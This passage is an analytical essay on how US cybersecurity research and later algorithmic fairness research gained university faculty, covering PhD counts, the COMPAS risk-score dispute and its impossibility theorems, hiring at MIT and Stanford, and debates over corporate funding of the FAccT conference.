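DeMillo said that university security programmes were "directly traceable" to gaps in skills that the challenges had exposed, which is hard to accept as it stands. Spafford had described the shortage of trained people to Congress six years before the meeting, and the NSA's centres, the scholarships and the NSF's grants were all running by 2003. DeMillo also led the meeting and works at one of the universities that expanded most. His more modest claim, that the NSF and other agencies considered the challenges when they reviewed proposals, is easier to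 believe.

The 2005 report dealt more with professors. The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, a group of academics and executives, estimated that US universities employed fewer than 250 active cybersecurity specialists, many of whom had no formal training in the field or little professional experience. Spafford had counted "a few score" in 1997, so the number may have tripled in eight years. The comparison is loose because neither count came with a strict definition. The counts are also not really independent, because Spafford sat on the committee and on the subcommittee that prepared the report.

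The committee wanted the government to at least double the number of researchers in civilian security by the end of the decade. It asked for another $90 million a year for the NSF, about four times what Spafford had proposed for his whole package in 1997. It also wanted steadier funding, so that people considering the field could expect a career in it. It asked for paid sabbaticals for professors who wanted to switch to security. Newcomers have no record in security to show reviewers, a serious disadvantage when a programme funds one proposal in twelve.

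The committee was also worried about secrecy. DARPA, which had helped to build the academic field, was classifying more of its programmes, but most academics have no security clearance and many universities refuse classified work. DARPA also put little or none of its security money into long-term basic research. The NSA spent about $50 million a year on security research, but only $3 million of it went to universities, much less than before.

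Doubling the field in five years required up to 250 more academics. By the highest estimate, US universities produced 50 security PhDs a year at the time, so every graduate would have had to become a professor to reach 250. If only three in 16 did so, as at the four centres in Spafford's survey, five years of graduates would have supplied fewer than 50. Most of the remaining academics would have had to switch from other fields.

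It is unclear whether the field met the target by 2010, but it had probably passed it by 2022. In 2022 the NSF had 1,000 active awards, which would mean about 500 lead researchers if each held two. This estimate is rough because some of these researchers were social scientists or education specialists, and other security researchers had no NSF grant.

### Counting the PhDs

The only estimates of security PhDs that cover the whole period come from Purdue. Rob Morton, who finished a doctorate under Spafford in 2024, compiled them partly with a search tool in Gemini, Google's AI system. They include theses on privacy and cryptography.

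| Period | Estimated US security PhDs a year | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1998 | 5–10 | About 3 from four centres, 1992–1997 (Spafford) |
| 1999–2010 | 30–50 | About 7 nationally, 2003 (NSF) |
| 2011 onwards | 100–150 or more | None |

These figures are rough, and CERIAS is careless with the earlier count. The two or three PhDs a year in Spafford's 1997 testimony covered only the four centres, so his figure is compatible with CERIAS's own national estimate of five to ten. But CERIAS now describes his figure as the national output, which contradicts that estimate. The CERIAS page also gives 1997 as the year Spafford joined Purdue, although he was already a professor there when the Morris worm spread in 1988.

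The gap in the second period is harder to explain. With an average of 30 to 50 a year from 1999 to 2010, the number in 2003 could have been low, but hardly as low as seven. The NSF did not explain how it counted, but it may have left out cryptography and privacy, or included only graduates of specialised centres.

How the field could have grown depends on whether it produced seven PhDs a year or 30 to 50. If 250 professors each had a 20-year career, about 12 would retire each year. Seven PhDs a year could not have replaced them even if all became professors, so any growth would have depended on people from other fields. With 30 to 50 a year, each professor would train between two and four successors over a career, which is enough for growth but well below the roughly eight typical of computer science.

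Purdue and Carnegie Mellon appear to have trained the most security PhDs. CERIAS credits Purdue with 400 to 500 between 1988 and 2024, Carnegie Mellon with more than 300, Georgia Tech with 150 to 180, and the University of California, Davis, with 120 to 150. Purdue updated its own figure from local records, and a similar search might find more graduates at the other universities too. Even so, only one of the four centres that Spafford described in 1997 is in the top three, which suggests that later hiring mattered more than an early start. Georgia Tech and Northeastern University in particular recruited faculty aggressively after 2010.

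### The German alternative

Germany created research positions more directly. CISPA, a centre for information security in Saarbrücken, began in 2011 at Saarland University with money from the federal research ministry. In 2019 it became a full member of the Helmholtz Association, a group of large national research centres that get about 90 per cent of their basic funding from the federal government and the rest from the states. CISPA hires its own research leaders, some on a tenure track, and its doctoral students get their degrees from the university.

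Under this arrangement, nobody has to persuade a computer science department to choose security over its other needs. The money is also permanent, unlike an NSF grant. But it is concentrated in one institution, so students at other German universities gain little unless their own departments hire security faculty too. The American programmes spread money across many universities. By the time 5,110 students had received scholarships, 98 institutions had active awards.

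### The attacks, the internet and the programmes

This expansion began before the attacks of September 2001. The NSA's centres, the scholarships, the Defense Department's postdocs and Trusted Computing all came first, but the attacks brought money and attention. Soon afterwards, the House science committee held several hearings on computer security, which led to the 2002 Act. The NSF's research funding for security doubled from $15 million in 2002 to $30 million in 2003, and Colwell told the committee that she was dealing with "a flood of proposals".

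Other fields gained far more. The Los Angeles Times' *9/11 spawned big changes on campus* (2011) reports that National Institutes of Health funding for microbiology rose thirtyfold, and that some microbiology programmes had been closing before scientists turned to germs such as anthrax. The new Department of Homeland Security planned to spend less than 1 per cent of its $803 million science budget on computer security.

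The focus on defence may have cost universities money. According to the House committee's staff, DARPA's spending on unclassified security research fell from about $90 million in 2000 to $30 million in 2003, partly because the agency turned to classified work on attacking enemy computers. That drop was four times as large as the NSF's increase between 2002 and 2003. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, disputed this account, saying that security work inside other programmes might bring the unclassified total to about $100 million. Companies also received some of this money, so it is hard to know how much universities lost.

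The spread of the internet would have increased demand for security researchers even without government money. Carnegie Mellon's response centre received reports of 82,094 incidents in 2002, almost four times as many as in 2000. Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, cost an estimated $3 billion in 2001, and in January 2003 another, Slammer, shut down cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre in Seattle. In 1996 Microsoft dismissed most of the flaws that Purdue's students found in Windows, but in early 2002 Bill Gates told its staff to make security a priority. Students could now see many more jobs in the field.

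Timing helps a little to separate these causes. A doctorate takes about seven years, so students who entered because of the 2002 Act or the first Cyber Trust grants would mostly have finished in 2009 or later. The rise to more than 100 security PhDs a year after 2010 fits that delay, but the yearly number of US computing doctorates also almost quadrupled between about 2000 and 2023. If Purdue's estimates are right, security's share was already 3 to 5 per cent in the early 2000s, and 100 to 150 PhDs would be about 3 or 4 per cent of the 2023 total. Most of the increase in security's share would then have come before the new grants could have produced many graduates, and security would afterwards have grown at about the same rate as the rest of computing.

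## How did algorithmic fairness gain professors after 2016?

Security gained many of its professors after the federal government began paying for its research, whereas fairness began to grow after a news investigation in 2016. The reporters published their data, and the dispute that followed raised a mathematical problem that theorists could work on with the tools and jobs they already had. Many of the first fairness professors were therefore people universities had hired for other work.

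### Scattered work before 2016

Some of the field's questions are much older than the field. In the 1960s, researchers studying educational testing asked whether the SAT, an American college admissions test, predicted grades equally well for black and white students. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a survey of fairness definitions, cites this work alongside papers on machine learning.

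Algorithmic bias had a few dedicated scholars by the late 1990s. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a "fully fledged academic endeavor" by then, which is generous if such an endeavour needs professors and doctoral students. Batya Friedman helped run a workshop on the subject at a 1995 conference on human-computer interaction. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok et al., 1996), the workshop's report, opens with an American voter confused by a new computerised punch card.

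The same year, Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published a better-known article that sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from society, for example if the designers of a ballot assume that every voter reads well. Technical bias comes from the machinery, such as a card reader that misses shallow holes. Emergent bias appears later, when people the designers did not have in mind start using the system.

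In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, of the University of Pisa, proposed discrimination-aware data mining, a way to search for discrimination in records of past decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 25 per cent of all loan applicants from one district, but 75 per cent of the minority applicants from that district. A regulator could set a limit on the ratio between the two rates, which here is three. The method could also help expose a bank that refused people by postcode without ever recording their race.

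Theoretical computer scientists arrived soon afterwards. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel wrote *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which they presented at a theory conference in 2012. Their central idea was that a program should treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) is the program's chance of making each possible decision about person x, and D measures how far apart two such sets of chances are. If two borrowers differ by 0.1, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points. But somebody has to supply d, and mathematics cannot settle which borrowers count as similar, which is a large part of the moral question.

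Dwork was already well known for her work on privacy. In their acknowledgements, she and her co-authors thanked the theorists Jon Kleinberg and Aaron Roth and the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Tal Zarsky. So a few theorists and legal scholars were discussing fairness together at least five years before the subject became famous. But researchers on fairness were spread across human-computer interaction, data mining and theory, and a department could easily see each of them as belonging to one of those fields.

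### The COMPAS investigation

In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts were using such scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. In one case it described, a black woman and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. She had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record. COMPAS gave her an 8, and she did not reoffend. A white man with two armed robberies on his record got a 3 and went on to commit grand theft.

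The reporters also had statistics, and explained their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They matched defendants to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more as a warning of higher risk. These are the results for the black and white defendants whom they could follow for two years:

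| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a high score. Northpointe, the company that made the program, pointed to the last row. A high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way whatever the defendant's race.

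By October, ProPublica had answered Northpointe's rebuttal, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court had cited the controversy in a ruling that still allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, according to academics writing in The Washington Post (2016). According to the course notes *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*, ProPublica's investigation greatly sped up research on fairness because its message was simple and its data were public.

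The COMPAS data was public, which may explain why this story drew in academics when the Morris worm of 1988 attracted few. Anyone could download the data and start work the same day, whereas research on network attacks required machines and technicians.

### Why both sides had their figures right

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that the two sides' findings were connected. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* first appeared in October 2016, five months after the investigation. In the revised version, Chouldechova (2017) related four quantities, each of which describes one group of defendants:

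- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program does not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Among the people it flags, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders for every reoffender. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of people whom the program flags wrongly. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

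FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people. In one group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The program flags 325 of them and about 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43 per cent. In the other group the base rate is 0.4, so 400 people reoffend. The program flags 260 of them and about 173 of the other 600, a false positive rate of 29 per cent. As in the earlier example of bank loans, the false positive rates differ only because the base rates do.

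The formula also shows that most of the gap ProPublica found in Broward County came from the difference in base rates. The false positive rates for black and white defendants were 21 percentage points apart. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, the gap would still have been about 15 to 17 points, depending on which group's values one uses.

The disparity can still cause harm. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives everyone with a high score the longest sentence in a range and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the width of the range multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the rates in the example above and a range of one to three years, people in the first group who would not reoffend would serve about three and a half months longer on average than those in the second.

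Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result a month before Chouldechova's first version. They studied probability scores instead of a cutoff, and set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in each group. People who reoffend should have the same average score, y, in both groups, and so should people who do not, x. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate:

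p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If p differs between the groups, x and y can each be the same in both groups only when y is 1 and x is 0. The program must give a 1 to everyone who will reoffend and a 0 to everyone else. So the three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to human judges who estimate probabilities.

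The base rates are still open to dispute. ProPublica could count only arrests, so if the police are more likely to arrest black people for the same behaviour, 51 and 39 per cent exaggerate the true difference in reoffending. ProPublica quoted Canadian researchers who raised this possibility about another risk score. The theorem holds whatever outcome a program predicts, but a program that predicts arrests accurately could be unfair in a way that none of these measures would reveal.

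The theorems also leave open which measure to give up. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". This left philosophers and lawyers plenty to work on, while theorists could look for weaker conditions that a program can meet. Theorists were still publishing on the limits of fairness criteria ten years later, for example in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026).

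All this probably helped people who needed tenure. Much of the early work on fairness was theory, and a theorist's colleagues could check a short proof without knowing anything about bail. Spafford, by contrast, had struggled in the early 1990s to get credit for a security tool because reviewers preferred theory.

### How seven researchers came to their posts

The following careers illustrate the main routes into the field. They are not a representative sample and lean towards well-known people at four prominent universities.

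Jon Kleinberg, a professor at Cornell University since the 1990s, switched at least partly to fairness from his work on networks, which included how to rank web pages by the links between them. He did not need a new post to work on fairness, and as a theorist he had no laboratory to convert. He then brought students into the subject. Manish Raghavan was his doctoral student when they proved their theorem, and two other Cornell students, Benjamin Laufer and A. Feder Cooper, worked with him on *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a study of the field's main conference.

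Chouldechova also had her faculty job before the investigation. Carnegie Mellon hired her in 2014 at Heinz College, a school of public policy and information systems. A paper on criminal sentencing is easy to justify in a public policy school, perhaps easier than in a statistics department.

Raghavan and Hoda Heidari were among the new PhDs who got faculty jobs in computing. Raghavan now holds a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the management school shares with electrical engineering and computer science, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. Heidari earned her doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, held postdoctoral posts at ETH Zurich and Cornell, and then joined the faculty at Carnegie Mellon. She was one of the two senior researchers on the conference study.

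Both had started their doctorates before COMPAS became known outside the courts. A student who started a doctorate in autumn 2016 because of the investigation, and took the median seven years, would have finished in 2023. Until then, departments that wanted a fairness researcher mostly had to choose from people who had taken up the subject during or after a doctorate. The field could gain such people quickly because theory and machine learning already had many doctoral students, who could change topic easily.

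In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden published an argument against treating unequal error rates as a sign of unfairness. In his example, everyone in two rooms holds a coin correctly labeled with its chance of landing heads. A program reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. It uses the only relevant information and treats everyone alike, so it seems perfectly fair. But if the coins in one room are more likely to land heads, the program's false positive rates will usually differ between the rooms. A critic can reply that courts have no such accurate labels for defendants, and that the information they do have may itself be the product of unfair treatment. Hedden now holds a joint post in philosophy and computing at MIT.

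Julian Nyarko is a law professor at Stanford University. According to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), he asked popular language models for advice about people whose names suggested a particular race or gender, and found large disparities in the answers. He has also shown that a risk score can become worse when it uses more information. If the data record arrests instead of crimes, a detail such as a defendant's neighbourhood may improve the prediction of arrests mainly because it reflects where the police patrol.

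Some appointments at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) gave new titles to existing faculty, which may bring money and colleagues but does not increase the number of professors. HAI made Nyarko an associate director in 2023, while his professorship remained in the law school. Stanford HAI (2023) announced his appointment along with those of two other people already on the faculty, a music professor and a scholar of intelligence agencies. Angèle Christin, a sociologist in Stanford's communication department who has studied how courts use risk scores, became a senior fellow at HAI in 2025.

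Four of these seven people (Kleinberg, Chouldechova, Nyarko and Christin) worked on fairness in posts that did not depend on the field's growth after 2016. Seven hand-picked careers cannot show how common this was, but it fits Morgan and colleagues' finding that other topics in computing reached most departments through people who were already there.

### New posts at MIT and Stanford

Universities also announced large programmes for AI and society. In October 2018, MIT (2018) committed $1 billion to the Schwarzman College of Computing, including a new building and 50 new faculty positions. It wanted to nearly double its academic capacity in computing, especially in AI. Half of the new positions are core posts, which the college opened to people in any area of computer science or AI. The college shares the other half with departments across the university.

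MIT searches for the shared posts under six themes, one of which is "Social, Economic, and Ethical Implications of Computing and Networks". That theme includes fairness research and much else. In autumn 2024 the management school and the economics department each advertised an assistant professorship under it. The management school's advertisement, MIT's *Assistant Professor Position in Social, Economic, and Ethical Implications of Computing* (2024), had a subject label for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and others for computational social science and social psychology. An economist who studied online markets could probably have applied for the economics post without having worked on fairness.

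The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing has filled 20 of its 25 shared posts, but it is less clear how many core posts it has filled. In June 2024 it welcomed ten new faculty members, who joined 40 it had already helped to hire (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2024). The total of 50 matches the number of positions MIT had promised, but some of these people took existing positions in departments. Another 11 followed in 2025, and their specialities include sustainable design and satellite remote sensing (MIT SHASS, *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes 11 new faculty for 2025*).

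The college's page on shared faculty names 13 people, of whom Raghavan and Hedden are the clearest fairness researchers. Most of the others combine computing with subjects such as chemical engineering, nuclear science, architecture or music. If the 13 are typical of the 20, MIT's shared posts have produced about three fairness professors. That is a substantial gain for one university in a small field, though far fewer than 50.

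Stanford's plan was smaller. In March 2019, Stanford HAI said it would hire at least 20 faculty members across the humanities, engineering, medicine, the arts and the basic sciences (*Stanford's New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science*, 2019). According to HIT Consultant (2019), ten of the 20 were to be junior fellows. About 200 existing professors had already agreed to give the institute some of their time.

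It is unclear how many of the 20 posts Stanford has filled. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson joined in 2020, and in 2025 Stanford HAI recruited Yejin Choi, who works on language models, from the University of Washington. Three assistant professors hold fellowships at HAI alongside posts in psychology, education and medicine. None of these five works mainly on fairness, although Choi studies how AI systems can respect a variety of human values. Speakers at the institute's launch had talked about biased programs in policing, hiring and facial recognition, but the new posts went mostly to people who study other effects of AI or use it in their own disciplines.

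HAI may have done more for fairness through its grants. It awarded $45 million to Stanford faculty between 2019 and 2024, and its co-director James Landay told The Stanford Daily that it had funded projects by more than 400 of them (*At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future*, 2024). One grant went to a team from computer science, statistics, paediatrics and other departments to develop "equitable" risk scores for diabetes care. Such grants can bring existing professors into fairness research within months, but some may leave the field when the money runs out. In the 2025 financial year, HAI spent $3.5 million on faculty fellows and research scholars, about a tenth of its total spending, compared with $12.6 million on research.

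### The problem of counting

Nobody seems to have published a count of fairness professors or PhDs, not even a rough one like Spafford's for security. The nearest figure is 918, the number of people Laufer and colleagues listed for a survey about the FAccT conference. The list included everyone they found who had written a paper in the main programme, reviewed submissions or helped organise the conference from 2018 to 2021.

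The list can't be used as a count of faculty because it includes students and company researchers as well as professors, in any country, and many of them may work on accountability or transparency instead of fairness. It also misses people who published on fairness only in machine learning conferences, philosophy journals or law reviews. Only 60 people answered the survey, too few to estimate how many were professors. Among the respondents, 44 said they had expertise in science or technology and 23 in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some choosing both. A count limited to computer science departments would probably leave out a sizeable part of the field.

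MIT's list of 13 names contains either two or four fairness professors, depending on the definition. Bailey Flanigan, who has a computer science doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, joined MIT in a post shared between political science and computing. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *New Faculty (2025-2026)* describes her work on sampling algorithms and on small assemblies of citizens who deliberate about policy. She co-wrote the 2021 paper *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, so a search for "fair" in paper titles would find her, although she studies how to choose people for a public role and not how to correct biased predictions. Paul Liang, another of the 13, works mainly on AI that combines text, images and sound, but he has also published on social biases in language models. By the one-paper standard of Morgan and colleagues, he belongs to the field too.

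Estimates for the whole field are at least as uncertain. If we guess that a quarter of the 918 people on the FAccT list were professors, there were about 230 in 2021. That would be close to the 2005 estimate of fewer than 250 security specialists at US universities, which came about thirty years after Denning's thesis.

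## How did company and government money affect fairness research?

Many of the first fairness professors already had university salaries, but they needed outside money to pay doctoral students and postdocs. Some of that money came from the companies whose products they studied, and critics argued that this made the field too gentle with those companies. The US government also funded fairness research, but in 2025 it began cancelling grants connected with diversity, including at least one for a project on bias in AI.

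### Who paid, and who chose

In 2019 the NSF and Amazon announced a joint programme on fairness in AI. Each promised up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. In its first call for proposals, the NSF offered $750,000 to $1.25 million per project for up to three years and expected six to nine awards. For the last round it lowered the range to between $600,000 and $1 million. The 13 winners the NSF listed in 2022 would share up to $9.5 million, an average of at most about $730,000 each. A team at Bowling Green State University planned to make risk scores in juvenile justice easier to explain, and one at Columbia University worked on fair auctions and pricing.

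The NSF alone chose which projects to fund. Amazon could not read the proposals or watch the reviews, and it paid its share through separate contracts or gifts. Its researchers could advise a project if the professor asked, and it could take the project's students as interns. The award figures on the NSF's website leave out Amazon's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so their total understates what the projects received.

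Even the full $20 million comes to less than $7 million a year, while the NSF was spending roughly $100 million a year on security research. Fairness researchers could also apply to other NSF programmes, so the real funding gap was smaller. The three-year grants also covered less than half the median time to a doctorate in computing, so a professor who took on a new student would need to find more money before the student finished.

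A larger federal grant followed in May 2023. *UMD to Lead New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (Ventsias, 2023) announced $20 million from the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS). The University of Maryland leads the institute, with three other universities.

TRAILS also makes small grants of its own. It awarded just over $750,000 to seven projects in July 2025 (TRAILS, 2025) and just over $515,000 to five more a year later (Ventsias, 2026). Three of those five involve assistant professors, who can use early results to apply for larger grants. Only some of this money funds fairness research. One project aims to make drones safer in cities, and another studies how people express trust in AI.

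Foundations helped pay for meetings. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, gave the FAccT conference $500,000 over three years, according to Luminate's *Advancing our understanding of the impacts of algorithmic systems*. The next conference, in Atlanta in January 2019, drew more than 500 people and opened with FAccT's first consortium for doctoral students.

Companies sponsored FAccT too. According to the *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), FAccT's income in 2022 was $775,000, of which $365,000 was sponsorship. Amazon, DeepMind and Sony AI gave $75,000 each, as did Luminate. Companies provided $260,000 in total, or 71 per cent of the sponsorship. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Benefits*, a sponsor that gave $75,000 got its logo on display, up to eight free registrations and a list of attendees who had agreed to share their contact details.

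Companies also paid individual researchers through research awards, doctoral fellowships, consulting and internships. These ties worried critics most, because the company itself usually decided whom to pay.

### The charge of capture

Critics say that company money can "capture" a field without bribery or censorship. This can start with the choice of topics. Professors need funding to pay their students, so they notice which proposals win it. If companies prefer problems that better software can solve, professors will write more proposals on topics like improving face recognition for dark-skinned people, and fewer on whether the police should use it at all.

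This could happen even in the NSF's programme with Amazon, where Amazon did not choose the grant recipients. The NSF expected a computer scientist to lead each project, required "computational innovation" and hoped the results would lead more people to accept AI systems. A sociologist who wanted to argue against risk scores in court would have struggled to qualify. The NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* explains that it wanted research on real systems so that companies could apply the results quickly.

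Companies also control access to their systems. Researchers who want to inspect a company's code or data often have to sign an agreement that limits what they can publish. If they expect to need the company's permission again, they also have a reason to soften their criticism.

The effects may then reach hiring. Students in well-funded groups can spend more time on research, and some can list a company fellowship or internship on their CVs. If they are more likely to become professors, they will train the next students in the same kind of work. This is the hardest part of the argument to check, because researchers would have to follow funded and unfunded students for years. Spafford described a similar cycle in military-funded security research.

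In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School tried to measure how common the ties were. They searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

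| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as share of known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares, which assume that none or all of the professors with unknown funding had taken company money. The shares among known cases are probably too high, because we can confirm that someone took company money from a single line about a Google award but need a full CV to rule it out.

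Abdalla and Abdalla also tried a broader definition of a tie, which added company funding during a doctorate or postdoc and any past job, internship or consulting work at one of the companies. On that definition, 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors whose history they could establish had a tie. However, a student's summer internship counted the same as a large research grant.

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies to the tobacco industry, which set up a research council in 1954. The council funded a good deal of sound science, but mostly on subjects other than the effects of smoking. Documents from later lawsuits showed that lawyers often chose the projects and refused any proposal that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents about technology companies' grants to universities, and wrote that they could not prove any intent to influence academics.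 They argued that the money distorts research whether or not the companies intend it to.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) made a more specific case in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, which FAccT itself published. Their main example was a paper from the 2021 conference about Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with short tests similar to IQ questions. Researchers at Northeastern University had checked the company's program against the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on discrimination in hiring, and found that it complied. Under this rule, if 50 per cent of the men pass, at least 40 per cent of the women should pass.

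Pymetrics paid the researchers, gave them access to its source code and set the scope of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. One of the academics sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The reviewers could not see the authors' names, and FAccT did not yet require full funding disclosures at the review stage. Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited".

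Young and colleagues objected to the audit's narrow scope as much as to the money. A program can meet the four-fifths rule and still give rejected applicants no explanation and no way to appeal. They argued that FAccT gave such papers the same authority as critical research by publishing them together. They wanted a public register of research funding across computing and many more activists at the conference, perhaps a majority.

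They also thought the team would probably not have submitted the paper if Pymetrics had failed the test, which is a reasonable guess. In medicine, drug trials paid for by the manufacturer are more likely to favour its product, partly because companies publish selectively. But the Northeastern team disclosed the arrangement in the paper, and they could not have seen the code without the company's permission.

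### What the ties do and do not prove

Among professors whose funding was known, 58 per cent of those who wrote about ethics had received company money, the same share as among AI professors in general. Companies may have been paying for AI research without singling out possible critics, and Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI figures to allow for this. Young and colleagues cited their study as evidence that "a large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American departments had received such funding. This is an overstatement, because the study found company funding for 19 of 49 people, some of them in Canada.

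Even at equal rates of company funding, the conflicts of interest can differ. A professor paid by Nvidia to design faster chips has no reason to praise Nvidia's conduct. Someone who takes Amazon's money while studying whether Amazon's products discriminate has a more obvious conflict.

A bigger weakness is that neither paper shows that funding changed anyone's findings. To show that, someone would have to compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers on similar questions. Medicine has many such comparisons because companies run many trials of similar drugs. Fairness papers vary much more, and 33 professors at four universities would be a very small sample.

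FAccT also published work that was awkward for industry while it was taking company sponsorship. According to Luminate, the 2019 programme included a paper exposing racial bias in an algorithm that guided health decisions for over 70 million Americans. In 2021 FAccT published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Timnit Gebru and others, some of whom had worked at Google. Young and colleagues say that Google had tried to censor it. Google fired two leaders of its AI ethics team around that time, and in March 2021 FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in protest, as Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* recounts. In this case, at least, Google had much more power over its own employees than over a conference it sponsored.

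### How FAccT changed its rules

FAccT then tightened its procedures. For the 2022 conference, its steering committee voted on every new sponsor and on any returning sponsor that drew at least two objections. The committee rejected Google and Meta but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Authors and executive committee members also had to give more detail about their funding that year.

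The executive committee also asked Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research and Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, to review the sponsorship policy. They found that 18 of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsored conferences, and seven of the 18 had ties to Microsoft. Barocas acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest.

Giving up company money would have been expensive. FAccT received $260,000 from companies in 2022, close to the $270,000 it spent on travel support, accessibility grants, diversity scholars and a community keynote. To replace that money with registration fees, the conference would have had to raise its fee income from $187,000 to $447,000. Barocas and Hildebrandt pointed out that foundations had ties to industry too, because many of them got their fortunes from it and invest in the same companies. A conference that turned to foundations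 might also take money that would otherwise go to civil rights groups.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations in July 2023, and FAccT has clearly adopted some of them. As before, FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* has sponsors pay into a common fund and gives them no say over papers or speakers. It now also states that accepting a sponsor's money does not imply endorsing its actions. But the reviewers asked FAccT to publish each sponsor's contribution online, and the organisers promise only to share the budget at a conference meeting and on the community's Slack channel. A new sponsor now faces a vote only if two committee members object, which is looser than the 2022 rule.

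These rules cover only the conference, so they may stop a sponsor from choosing papers, but they do not affect the grants and fellowships that paid for the research. The review left out sponsored research because the executive committee had asked only about the conference.

### The federal reversal

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, which had directed agencies to address algorithmic discrimination. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST, one of the two agencies that fund TRAILS, remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks.

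The NSF had already begun to terminate grants that spring. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reported that the agency had ended more than 380, including one held by a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. That description fits Bias Reduction in Medical Information (BRIMI), a University of Connecticut project that won an award in the last round of the programme with Amazon, though it could be a different project.

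Most of the other documented terminations had little to do with fairness. The same 380 included projects on internet censorship in China and Iran and on environmental change in the Arctic. The Diamondback (2025) reported that several University of Maryland professors lost NSF grants within a month. One of them, Diane Jass Ketelhut, had been helping teachers bring computational thinking into science lessons. TRAILS, at the same university, was still awarding grants in August 2026.

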